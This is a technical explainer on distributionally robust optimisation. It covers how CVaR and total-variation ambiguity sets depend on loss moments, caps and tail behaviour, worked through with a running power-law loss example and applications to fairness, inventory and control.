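# Distributionally robust optimisation with CVaR and total-variation ambiguity sets: what the guarantees assume about moments

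## What is distributionally robust optimisation, and where do moments enter?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way to train a model, or make any other decision, so that it performs tolerably well under every probability distribution in some set, not only the one estimated from the data. Operations researchers developed it for problems such as stock control. Machine learning researchers later adopted it for models whose data in use differ from their training data.

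Ordinary training starts from n examples z₁, …, zₙ and a loss ℓ(θ, z), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. It looks for the θ with the smallest average loss:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

The average stands in for the expected loss on future examples. That works if the sample is large enough and if future examples come from the same distribution. The robust problem drops the second condition and puts a whole set 𝒬 of distributions in place of the one:

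minimise over θ: sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)]

Here E_Q is the expectation when the example Z has distribution Q, and "sup" is the least upper bound, which can be infinite. The set 𝒬 is the ambiguity set, and the inner quantity is the worst-case risk. Often 𝒬 is a ball, meaning the set of all distributions Q within some distance r, the radius, of a nominal distribution P, which is either a fitted model or the training sample itself. A ball of radius zero around the sample gives ordinary training. If 𝒬 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome matters, as Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) point out in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

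### A short history

Decision theory has long judged decisions by their worst case. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with a known half-and-half mix of colours and one with an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, even when the odds on the other are no worse. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler modelled this preference with a decision-maker who holds a set of distributions and maximises the smallest expected utility over the set. If loss is negative utility, this is the same as minimising the largest expected loss, which is the robust problem.

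The engineering side began earlier. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how many papers a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand, and Rahimian and Mehrotra call this arguably the first work of the kind. Soyster's 1973 robust optimisation used no probabilities and guarded against the worst value of each unknown parameter, which tends to give very cautious decisions. Delage and Ye introduced the name "distributionally robust optimisation" in 2010.

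Early ambiguity sets followed Scarf and fixed a few moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so such a set always contains implausible members, however much data one has (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) and Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016) therefore used balls around a reference distribution, which can shrink as data accumulate. Machine learning adopted these balls soon afterwards. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that protecting against shifts within a divergence ball amounts to training on the tail of the loss, since only losses above a threshold count. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the set through the losses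 that the available decisions produce, whereas older methods define it independently of the loss.

### Density ratios and divergences

A ball needs a distance. For the distances that matter here it helps to picture an opponent who picks Q in order to make the loss large. The opponent's tool is the density ratio w(z) = dQ/dP(z), which tells how many times likelier z is under Q than under P. If P is a sample of n equally weighted examples and Q gives example i the probability qᵢ, then wᵢ = n·qᵢ. Write L for the loss of a fixed model. Then

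E_Q[L] = E_P[w·L], with w ≥ 0 and E_P[w] = 1,

so that choosing a distribution comes down to choosing non-negative weights that average one.

A φ-divergence uses the weights w to measure how far Q is from P. It is defined as D(Q, P) = E_P[φ(w)], where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. If Q equals P, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. The ball of radius r contains every Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r. The table below shows the usual choices of φ, as listed by Kuhn and colleagues, and the value of each divergence in two cases. In both, the opponent moves 0.09 of probability onto one bad event and takes it proportionally from everything else. The event starts with probability 0.01 in case A and 0.0001 in case B.

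| Divergence | φ(s) | What it penalises | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½·\|s − 1\| | the amount of probability that moves, wherever it goes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| KL (Kullback-Leibler) | s·log s − s + 1 | large ratios, only a little more than in proportion | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| χ² | (s − 1)² | the variance of the ratio | 0.82 | 81 |
| Polynomial, degree k > 1 | (sᵏ − k·s + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)) | large ratios, by their k-th power | 1.62 (k = 3) | 12,190 (k = 3) |

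The polynomial (Cressie-Read) family gives half the χ²-divergence at k = 2 and tends to KL as k falls to 1. Total variation also has a more familiar definition as the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same event.

In the last two columns, making the event a hundred times rarer leaves the total variation divergence unchanged, multiplies the KL divergence by less than four and multiplies the χ² divergence by about a hundred. Very large losses occur on very rare events, so how fast φ grows determines how much probability an opponent can add to the far tail without leaving the ambiguity set.

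The formula E_P[φ(w)] applies only when Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q gives no probability to events that P rules out. For KL, χ² and every polynomial divergence with k above 1, this is no restriction, because φ grows faster than linearly and the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to such events. Under total variation the divergence stays finite, so Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the full ball from the restricted one, which contains only absolutely continuous distributions. When P is the empirical distribution of a sample, the restricted ball contains only reweightings of the observed examples, while the full ball also contains distributions with some mass on unobserved outcomes. Papers often use the restricted ball, so readers have to check which one a result concerns.

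### VaR, CVaR and the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

Value-at-risk (VaR) at tail fraction α is the smallest level t that the loss L exceeds with probability at most α. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at tail fraction α is the average of the worst α share of losses. Much of the finance literature labels both by the confidence level 1 − α, so a "95% CVaR" there is CVaR at α = 0.05.

If L has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected loss given that L is at or above VaR. With a finite sample, the worst share may include only part of an example. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, take six equally likely losses f₁ to f₆ in rising order. At α = 1/3, the CVaR is the average of f₅ and f₆. At α = 5/12, the worst share consists of f₆, f₅ and half of f₄, with weights 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

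VaR alone can mislead because it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) report a hedge for a portfolio of Japanese shares and options whose VaR at α = 0.05 was −205,927, meaning a gain of at least 205,927 with probability 0.95. The hedge's CVaR was a loss of 1,183,040.

The same paper contains the formula that made CVaR practical to optimise:

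CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. To see why the best t is the VaR, raise t by a small amount h. The first term goes up by h. The excess (L − t)₊ goes down by h whenever L is above t, which happens with probability P(L > t), so the second term falls by h·P(L > t)/α. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

1 − P(L > t)/α.

The derivative with respect to t is negative when more than a share α of losses lies above t, positive when less than α does, and zero when exactly α does, which happens when t is the VaR. The expression is convex, so this is its minimum. Substituting t = VaR gives VaR plus the average excess over VaR within the worst α share of losses, which is the average loss in that share. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a continuous loss distribution for simplicity, but the formula holds without that assumption,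 as Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*.

In training, one can therefore minimise over θ and t together, with a sample average in place of the expectation, without computing the VaR first. The problem stays convex if the loss is convex in θ.

CVaR is also a worst-case risk, equal to the largest expected loss over all distributions Q whose density ratio never exceeds 1/α. The Q that attains this maximum puts weight 1/α on the worst α share of losses and no weight on the rest.

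### Moments, tails and a running example

The moment of order p of a non-negative loss is E[Lᵖ]. The first moment is the mean, and the variance is finite exactly when the second moment is. Whether a moment is finite depends on how fast P(L > x) falls as x grows, since

E[Lᵖ] = ∫ p·xᵖ⁻¹·P(L > x) dx, over x from 0 to infinity.

If P(L > x) falls like x⁻ᵃ, then a is called the tail index. The integrand then behaves like xᵖ⁻¹⁻ᵃ, so the integral converges if p < a and diverges otherwise.

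A loss L is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so that E[exp(sL)] is infinite for every s > 0. Authors use the term for conditions of quite different strength, so "robust to heavy tails" is a much weaker claim in some papers than in others. Fang and colleagues extend their results to "heavier-tailed sub-Weibull losses", whose tails may fall more slowly than an exponential but still fast enough that every moment is finite. Mulumudi and colleagues require only a finite moment of order 1 + λ, with λ between 0 and 1, which allows losses with infinite variance.

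The running example is a loss L that is at least 1 and has density 2/x³. Then P(L > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so the tail index is 2. The mean is the integral of x·2/x³ = 2/x² from 1 to infinity, which is 2. The second moment is the integral of x²·2/x³ = 2/x over the same range, which diverges, so the variance is infinite. The divergence is only logarithmic: losses up to 1,000 contribute 13.8 to the second moment, and losses up to a million contribute 27.6. Every moment of positive order p below 2 is finite and equals 2/(2 − p).

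VaR solves 1/t² = α, so VaR = 1/√α. For CVaR, the expected excess over a threshold t ≥ 1 is the integral of 1/x² from t to infinity, which is 1/t. The Rockafellar-Uryasev expression becomes

t + 1/(α·t),

with its minimum at t = 1/√α and minimum value 2/√α. At α = 0.025 the expression is t + 40/t. It equals 13 at t = 5, 13 again at t = 8, and 12.649 at the minimum, t = 6.325. So the VaR is 6.325 and the CVaR is 12.649.

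In this example CVaR is twice VaR at every tail fraction. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's figures for a portfolio with normally distributed returns, CVaR is 43% above VaR at α = 0.10 but only 16% above it at α = 0.01. With a normal loss, the threshold for the worst one per cent of outcomes therefore shows roughly how bad those outcomes are. With a power-law loss of tail index a > 1, the relative gap persists far out in the tail, where VaR approaches a share (a − 1)/a of CVaR. This share is three quarters at a = 4, half in the running example, and less than half if a is below 2.

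### Where a moment assumption can enter

Claims about robust training with heavy-tailed losses tend to run together three requirements that have little to do with one another.

*The worst-case risk must be finite.* Whether it is depends on the nominal distribution, the loss and the ball, not on any data. If the worst-case risk is infinite for every θ, the robust problem cannot rank one model above another. The moments required differ sharply between balls. A full total variation ball can give an infinite worst case even around a thin-tailed distribution, and KL and χ² balls require different moments from each other. A finite mean under the nominal distribution does not guarantee a finite worst-case risk, because a KL-type ball around such a distribution may contain distributions with infinite means, according to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*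 (2025).

Even when the worst-case risk under the true distribution is finite, a training run must estimate it from n examples, and the moments of the loss govern how quickly the estimate approaches the true value. Every moment of a finite sample is finite, so if the sample itself is the nominal distribution, a restricted ball around it always gives a finite worst case, even when the corresponding quantity for the true distribution is infinite. A single run of the optimiser therefore won't reveal the problem. In the running example, the sample variance is also finite, but it typically grows like log n.

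*Corrupted data must not destroy the estimate.* Contamination means that a share ε of the training data has been replaced with arbitrary points. With 1,000 draws of the running loss and α = 0.025, CVaR averages the worst 25 losses, so replacing one of them with a loss of a million adds about 40,000 to an estimate that should be near 12.6. Any defence has to discount very large losses, including some genuine ones. A moment bound limits the error this causes. For example, clipping the running loss at B lowers its mean by only 1/B.

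This last requirement conflicts with the purpose of DRO, which is to take large losses more seriously. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimising against the *best* distribution in the ambiguity set, where DRO uses the worst, recovers many of the estimators that statisticians use against outliers. Mulumudi and colleagues' analysis of CVaR gives separate results for clean heavy-tailed samples and contaminated ones.

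A theorem for bounded losses can hide all three requirements. If L always lies between 0 and M, the worst-case risk is at most M for any ambiguity set. The variance is at most M²/4, so sample averages converge at the usual rate. Contamination of a share ε moves CVaR by at most εM/α. No moment appears in these bounds, but all three depend on M. Clipping the loss in the running example at M = 100 lowers its CVaR at α = 0.025 only from 12.649 to 12.249, but the contamination bound for ε = 0.01 is then 40, more than three times the CVaR itself. That bound is fairly close to the actual effect of replacing the smallest one per cent of losses with values of 100, which raises the CVaR by about 37, from 12.2 to 49.4.

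## What does a CVaR guarantee cover, and which moment does it need?

If an ambiguity set contains the nominal distribution, its worst-case risk is at least the nominal mean loss. When the loss has no upper limit, a finite worst case therefore requires at least a finite mean. For CVaR, a finite mean is enough, because its ambiguity set caps the density ratio. This cap also determines which shifts a CVaR guarantee covers.

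### From a threshold to a set of distributions

That CVaR is the largest mean under density ratios of at most 1/α follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. Take any weights w = dQ/dP that lie between 0 and 1/α, and any threshold t. Since the weights average one,

E[w·L] = t + E[w·(L − t)] ≤ t + E[(L − t)₊]/α.

The inequality follows from dropping the cases where L is below t and replacing w by its cap in the rest. It holds for every t, including the t that minimises the right-hand side, so no weights can give a mean above CVaR.

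When t equals VaR, the inequality becomes an equality for the weights that put 1/α on the worst α share of losses and 0 on the rest. If losses exactly at VaR have positive probability, they get the remaining weight. This is always possible because P(L > VaR) ≤ α ≤ P(L ≥ VaR), as *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) points out.

This makes the CVaR set an extreme kind of φ-divergence ball. Its φ is 0 for ratios up to 1/α and infinite for larger ones, so every distribution is at distance zero or infinity, and every finite radius gives the same ball.

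### Every subpopulation above a certain size

The distributions in the CVaR set are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data, and CVaR is the highest mean loss among them. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* interprets the set this way. To see why, suppose the nominal distribution is a mixture, P = β·Q + (1 − β)·R, with β at least α. Then β·Q cannot exceed P anywhere, so the ratio dQ/dP is at most 1/β, which is at most 1/α. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds 1/α, then P − α·Q is nowhere negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives a distribution R that completes a mixture in which Q has share α.

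Such a subpopulation need not be a recognisable group. It may include a fraction of every kind of example, as if each example z were kept with probability α·w(z) and otherwise discarded. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as the result of deleting low-loss data. At α = 0.1, the opponent may delete up to 90% of the data but may not add any.

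Suppose a model's loss is 1 on every member of a majority (90% of the data) and 5 on every member of a minority (10%). The mean loss is 1.4. At α = 0.1, the worst subpopulation is the minority, and CVaR is 5. At α = 0.2, the minority is too small to fill the worst subpopulation, so half of that subpopulation comes from the majority and CVaR is only 3. Reporting 3 as the worst case would understate the minority's loss. For a non-negative loss, the best bound CVaR gives on the mean loss of a group with a share β below α is α/β times CVaR, which is 6 here.

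Now suppose that losses vary within the majority, with a loss of 8 for members who make up a tenth of all the data and 0.125 for the other members. The group means are still 1 and 5, but CVaR at α = 0.1 rises to 8, and the worst subpopulation no longer contains anyone from the minority. CVaR is still a correct upper bound on the minority's mean loss of 5, but minimising it now directs training effort to the group that the model already serves better. With group labels, one could apply the cap to whole groups, so that no group's weight exceeds its share divided by α. *Fisher-Glass Learning* contains this version, which again gives 5 here.

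The choice of α also affects which model is best. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* considers estimating a single centre under squared error when each group is normally distributed around its own centre. If 90% of the data is centred at 0 and 10% at 10, the best estimate at α = 1 is the ordinary mean, 1. As α falls towards zero, the best estimate moves towards 5, the point that minimises the maximum distance to the two centres.

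Usually nobody knows how small the smallest relevant group is. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) therefore starts with an acceptable mean loss and finds the smallest α at which the worst subpopulation's mean loss doesn't exceed it. If a mean loss of 10 is acceptable in the running example, solving 2/√α = 10 gives α = 0.04. Every subpopulation with at least 4% of the data then has a mean loss of at most 10.

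### A finite mean is enough

For a non-negative loss, the cap w ≤ 1/α gives E[w·L] ≤ E[L]/α immediately. Together with the lower bound from the nominal distribution,

E[L] ≤ CVaR ≤ E[L]/α.

CVaR is finite exactly when the mean is. A loss with P(L > x) = 1/x for x ≥ 1 has an infinite mean, and its CVaR is infinite at every α.

If only the mean is known, the upper bound cannot be improved, because it is exact for any loss that is zero outside its worst α share. One example is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, when the error rate is at most α. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CVaR of the zero-one loss is the smaller of 1 and the error rate divided by α. A classifier with a 2% error rate therefore has a CVaR of 0.2 at α = 0.1.

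Most losses are less concentrated than that, and a higher moment then gives a better bound when α is small. Take a power p above 1. Under any Q in the set, the mean of L is at most the p-th root of the mean of Lᵖ, by Jensen's inequality. Applying the cap to Lᵖ gives E_Q[Lᵖ] ≤ E[Lᵖ]/α. Together,

CVaR ≤ α^(−1/p) · ‖L‖ₚ, where ‖L‖ₚ = (E[Lᵖ])^(1/p) is the p-norm of the loss.

In the running example with p = 1.5, the moment E[L^1.5] is 2/(2 − 1.5) = 4, so the norm is 4^(2/3) = 2.52. The factor α^(−2/3) is 4.64 at α = 0.1 and 21.5 at α = 0.01.

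The same argument works for the excess over a threshold, and for every t it gives

CVaR ≤ t + α^(−1/p) · ‖(L − t)₊‖ₚ.

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) bound the loss of the worst subpopulation from above by minimising expressions of this form over t. For the loss in the running example and t ≥ 1, the 1.5th moment of the excess over t is 2.356/√t. The bound is smallest at t = 2.13 for α = 0.1 and at t = 6.73 for α = 0.01.

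| Running example | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR itself | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Bound with p = 1.5 and the best threshold | 8.5 | 26.9 |
| Bound with p = 1.5 and no threshold | 11.7 | 54.3 |
| Mean divided by α | 20 | 200 |

Cutting α tenfold multiplies the mean bound by 10, the plain p-norm bound with p = 1.5 by 4.6, and CVaR itself by 3.2. For this loss, the plain bound's growth rate gets closer to CVaR's as p approaches 2, but the norm also grows and is infinite at p = 2. At α = 0.01, the plain bound reaches its minimum of 45.6 near p = 1.74. A higher moment does not always give a lower bound, since with p = 1.5 the plain bound is below the mean bound only if α is less than one half.

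CVaR can be finite without a higher moment. Mulumudi and colleagues require the moment of order 1 + λ in order to learn CVaR from a sample.

### The tails that the cap leaves out

Apply the cap to the event that the loss exceeds x, and it becomes a statement about tails:

Q(L > x) ≤ P(L > x)/α for every x.

An opponent can make extreme losses up to 1/α times as likely, but cannot make their probability fall more slowly as the losses grow. In the running example at α = 0.01, every distribution in the set satisfies Q(L > x) ≤ 100/x², so all moments of order below 2 remain finite.

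Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) make the same point with densities in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*. If an alternative density has a heavier right tail than the nominal one, their ratio grows without limit and eventually exceeds the cap. The set therefore excludes all such distributions, although the authors note that heavy-tailed losses are often the real threat in financial risk management. If the nominal distribution is a fitted normal, every member of the set has a tail at most 1/α times the normal one. If it is the empirical distribution of a sample, every member gives zero probability to losses larger than the largest in the sample.

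A very small change can take a distribution outside the CVaR ambiguity set. Replacing a thousandth of the probability of the loss in the running example with a loss whose tail is 1/x makes the mean infinite, while CVaR at α = 0.01, computed from the original distribution, is still 20. Ordinary amounts of data would not reveal the change, because the new component contributes as much to the tail as the old one only once losses reach about 1,000, and losses above that level occur about twice in a million draws. Lowering α does not help, since the set then admits larger multiples of the original tail but still no tail that decays more slowly.

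A distribution outside the set can still satisfy the bound. For example, a loss with density 1.5/x^2.5 has a heavier tail than the running example, yet its mean is 3, far below 20. The CVaR calculation gives no reason to expect this. If an opponent could add probability at arbitrary losses as well as delete it, they could choose any distribution in the total variation ball, and the worst case would include both the largest possible loss and a CVaR term.

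### Unknown minorities

The subpopulation reading made DRO attractive to fairness researchers. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered a service, such as speech recognition, whose developer cannot observe which groups its users belong to. Training on the average loss favours the majority. Members of the minority get worse results, some of them leave, and the next model trains on even less of their data. Bounding the loss of every subpopulation above a given size can interrupt this cycle without group labels.

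Hashimoto and colleagues used a χ² ball of radius (1/α − 1)² instead of the CVaR set because it was easy to optimise and did better than other divergence balls in their trials. For α up to one half, the ball contains every subpopulation of share α or more, since no weight between 0 and 1/α differs from one by more than 1/α − 1. But a radius of 1/α − 1 would be enough, because such weights have a mean square of at most 1/α. At α = 0.1 that radius is 9, while their formula gives 81. The χ² ball also needs a stronger moment condition than the CVaR set, because its dual formula squares the excess loss. In the running example their bound is infinite, although the worst tenth of the data has a mean loss of 6.3.

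Hashimoto and colleagues used much less extreme losses in their experiments. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary logistic regression rapidly lost accuracy on the minority after about 300 rounds in most runs, while robust training held accuracy at 0.8. They also built simple autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English, collected feedback from 1,000 crowdworkers and used it to simulate how the user base would change. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. They still called the method unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

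In classification, a guarantee that covers every subpopulation may give no extra protection. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under the zero-one loss, the worst-case risk over a φ-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case risk stays below 1. For CVaR, this follows from the formula of Zhai and colleagues. The worst-case distribution puts as much weight as it can on the misclassified examples, so the risk depends only on how many there are, not on which ones they are. Training normally uses a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which only partly avoids the problem. Hu and colleagues show that robust training of a binary classifier then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

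Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by picking one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. A single classifier with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. A model that picks at random among five such classifiers, at least four of which are right on every example, still has an average accuracy of 90%. But no example has an expected loss above 0.2, and CVaR falls to 0.2.

Noise makes the set too wide in regression as well. Duchi and colleagues object that CVaR of the individual losses singles out examples whose observed loss is high, possibly by chance, when the concern is with groups whose expected loss is high. Suppose the loss in the running example has the same distribution whatever the input X. Then every group defined by its inputs has a mean loss of 2, but CVaR at α = 0.1 is 6.3. They therefore allow only subpopulations defined by X, which means taking the CVaR of the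 average loss given X. This equals 2 at every α in the example, and in general a finite first moment is still enough. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* uses the choice of variables to control how conservative the evaluation is, from subpopulations over inputs and labels together, the most conservative, to subpopulations over a single variable, the least.

The narrower set relies on the assumption that labels depend on inputs in the same way in every group. Duchi and colleagues consider this too optimistic for tasks such as predicting reoffending, where unrecorded income or location may matter, and add a version that allows for such hidden variables. The average loss given X is also hard to estimate when each input occurs only once. With n data points and d input variables, the error term in their main theorem shrinks like n^(−(p − 1)/(d + 1)), where p is the power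 in the moment bound they minimise. At p = 2 and d = 9, halving that term takes about a thousand times as much data, although the method did well in their experiments even with many variables.

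## Why does a total-variation ball need a bounded loss or a moment bound?

In a total variation ball of radius r, the opponent can delete good outcomes and also add bad ones, though the CVaR set does not allow additions. The opponent can move up to r of the nominal distribution P's probability to any outcomes, and moving it to a catastrophic outcome uses no more of the radius than moving it to a mildly bad one.

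### The worst-case formula

Let L_max be the largest loss that any possible outcome can produce, and write C(s) for CVaR at tail fraction s under P. For a radius r between 0 and 1, the worst-case mean over the ball is

r · L_max + (1 − r) · C(1 − r).

When r is small, the tail fraction 1 − r is close to one, so C(1 − r) is the mean loss after removing only the lowest fraction r of losses.

To prove the formula, take any Q in the ball and split it in two. One part is what Q shares with P, which at every outcome is the smaller of the two probabilities. The other part is new, and consists of whatever Q has in excess of P. If the new part has mass m, then m is the total variation distance between Q and P, so m ≤ r. The new part adds at most m·L_max to the mean. The shared part has mass 1 − m and nowhere exceeds P. After rescaling to a total of one, its density ratio is therefore at most 1/(1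 − m), and its mean is at most C(1 − m). Together,

E_Q[L] ≤ m · L_max + (1 − m) · C(1 − m).

The right-hand side is the mean loss after replacing the lowest share m of losses with L_max. This mean cannot fall as m grows, so setting m = r gives an upper bound for the whole ball. The opponent reaches this bound by moving the share r of probability with the lowest losses to an outcome with loss L_max.

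Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula for a compact set of outcomes and an upper semicontinuous loss, which together guarantee that some outcome has the loss L_max. They informally describe the worst-case distribution as moving probability away from the high losses, but the construction in their proof takes it from the lowest ones. The proof uses a dual problem, whose solution is the smallest upper bound on the worst case. One constraint requires a combination of the dual's two variables to be at least L_max.

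### No positive radius is small enough

If the loss has no upper limit, no finite values can satisfy that constraint, and the worst-case mean is infinite. This can also be shown directly. If the opponent keeps a share 1 − r of P and puts the remaining r on an outcome with loss x, the mean of a non-negative loss is at least r·x, and x can be arbitrarily large. Even if r is one in a million, an outcome with a loss of a billion adds 1,000 to the mean.

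This argument does not depend on the tail of the training distribution P. The worst case is infinite even if P is a normal distribution or a single point with loss zero, so no assumption about the moments of P can make it finite. Replacing the mean with CVaR does not help, because CVaR is never below the mean.

Allowing only outcomes that are possible under P does not help either. Jin and colleagues impose this restriction and still find an infinite worst case for a broad class of risk measures, including CVaR, whenever losses are unbounded under P. The restriction replaces L_max in the formula with the essential supremum of L, the lowest level that L exceeds with probability zero under P. This is also infinite in the running example. An opponent with r = 0.01 can spread that probability over the losses above 1,000, in proportion to P. Those losses average 2,000, so the mean rises by about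 20. If the opponent uses only losses above 100,000, the mean rises by about 2,000. The restricted ball gives a finite value only if the loss is bounded under P, as it is when P is the empirical distribution of a finite sample.

More data can justify a smaller radius, but never a radius of zero. If two distributions are within total variation distance r, a test based on n independent observations can detect a change from one to the other with probability at most n·r above its false-alarm rate. With 10,000 observations and r at one in a million, that margin is at most 0.01, so the sample cannot reliably show whether the mean loss in use will be 2 or 2,000.

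### The cap sets the answer

Capping the loss makes the worst case finite. In the running example, let every loss above B count as B. The capped loss has mean 2 − 1/B. The lowest one per cent of losses lie between 1 and 1.005 and contribute 0.010 to this mean. Moving them to B gives, at r = 0.01,

worst-case mean = 0.01·B + 1.990 − 1/B.

| Cap B | Mean under P | Worst-case mean at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
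| 10 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 11.99 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 101.99 |

Raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 changes only one draw in 10,000 and adds 0.01 to the ordinary mean, but it raises the worst-case mean from 2.98 to about 102. With the higher cap, the radius would have to shrink to 0.0001 to bring the worst-case mean back to 3.

The cap can also affect which model looks better. Suppose one model's loss follows the running example and another model has a loss of 50 on every outcome. The second model's worst-case mean is 50 at any radius. At r = 0.01, the robust problem selects the first model if the cap is 100 and the second if the cap is 10,000, and the choice switches at a cap of about 4,800. Someone who picks a large cap to be safe may therefore end up with a model whose average loss is 25 times as high.

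In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) calculate how fast the worst-case mean rises as the radius grows from zero. Their radius is twice r because they measure total variation on a scale that runs to 2. For a loss with finitely many values, the worst-case mean rises at a rate equal to the largest loss minus the smallest. The same rule works for the running example with a cap of 100, although it has a continuous part. The range is 99, so a radius of 0.01 adds 0.99 to the mean of 1.99. For a small radius, robust training is therefore close to ordinary training with a penalty of r times the range of the losses. With a smooth divergence such as χ², the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation, which depends on all the losses, not just the largest and smallest.

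If the objective is CVaR at tail fraction α, the rate is larger. Gotoh and colleagues' formula for it is (L_max − VaR)/α. The exact worst case is also easy to find. As long as r is below α, the opponent fills a share r of the probability with losses of L_max, and the rest of the worst α share comes from the top of P:

worst-case CVaR = (r/α) · L_max + (1 − r/α) · C(α − r).

For α = 0.05 and r = 0.01, CVaR under P is 8.7. The worst-case CVaR is 27.8 if the loss is capped at 100, and 2,008 if it is capped at 10,000. Once r reaches α, the worst-case CVaR equals L_max and no longer depends on P.

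### Bounded costs in inventory and control

In some applications the problem itself caps the loss. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor Problems with Variation Distance* (Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello) studies a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. In the classic version, unmet demand costs the seller nothing beyond the missed profit. The worst outcome is then the lowest possible demand, which leaves the most unsold stock. That loss is finite even if demand has no upper limit, so the formula applies. The best order is a quantile of demand. If the best order under P is the 75th percentile, a radius of 0.05 lowers it to the 70th.

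If the seller must instead serve every customer eventually and pays extra for late units, the cost grows without limit as demand grows, and Rahimian and colleagues require bounded demand. But the limit on demand may affect the reported cost much more than the decision. Suppose each unit costs 1 to buy in advance, each leftover unit costs 1 to store and each missing unit costs 4. Let demand have the distribution of the running loss, cut off at some large B. By their formulas, a radius of 0.01 raises the best order from 1.58 to 1.60, whether B is 100 or 10,000.

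The worst-case cost depends on B. If the seller has ordered x, a demand of B costs 4B − 3x, so putting one per cent of probability there adds about 4 when B is 100 and about 400 when B is 10,000. Almost all of this is 0.04·B, which is the same for every order and so doesn't affect which order is best. There is no such common term when comparing the model with a constant loss of 50 to the model with a power-law loss, because the gap between their maximum losses grows with the cap. Whether a crude cap does harm therefore depends on how much the candidate decisions' losses differ at the extreme.

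Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance*, use the formula to steer a system under random disturbances. Their controller plans a few steps ahead and replans as the system moves. They assume each disturbance takes one of finitely many values, so L_max is the largest of finitely many costs.

Dixit and colleagues also want the system to stay within a safe region with high probability under every distribution in the ball. The loss is 1 if the system leaves the region and 0 otherwise. If the probability of leaving is q under P, the formula gives a worst case of q + r, capped at 1. To keep the worst case below 5% with a radius of 0.02, the controller must keep the probability under P below 3%. If the radius is above 0.05, no controller can meet the requirement, so they advise reducing the radius or relaxing the limit. This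 requirement needs no moment bound because the loss cannot exceed 1.

### A moment bound in place of a cap

When no cap is natural, one can instead remove from the ball those distributions that have too much loss far out in the tail. Let L be non-negative, and suppose that every distribution Q in the ambiguity set satisfies

E_Q[Lᵖ] ≤ M

for some fixed p above 1 and some finite M. The worst-case mean is then finite for an unbounded loss as well.

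The derivation uses the same split of Q into a shared part and a new part. The shared part nowhere exceeds P, so its contribution to the mean is at most E_P[L]. The increase in the mean is therefore at most the contribution of the new part, which has mass m ≤ r. The new part contributes at most M to E_Q[Lᵖ], so the average of Lᵖ over the new part is at most M/m. By Hölder's inequality, the average of L over it is at most the p-th root of that, (M/m)^(1/p). Multiplying by the mass m gives

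E_Q[L] − E_P[L] ≤ m · (M/m)^(1/p) = M^(1/p) · m^(1 − 1/p) ≤ M^(1/p) · r^(1 − 1/p).

The bound shrinks to zero with r because p is above 1. With p = 1, the exponent of r is zero and the bound is M at every radius. A bound on the mean alone therefore keeps the worst case finite but doesn't force the increase in the mean to shrink with r. For example, an opponent can put probability r at a loss of M/r and raise a mean of zero to M, however small r is. At the other extreme, if L never exceeds B, then M = Bᵖ works for every p, and as p grows the bound approaches r·B, which matches the first term of the total variation formula.

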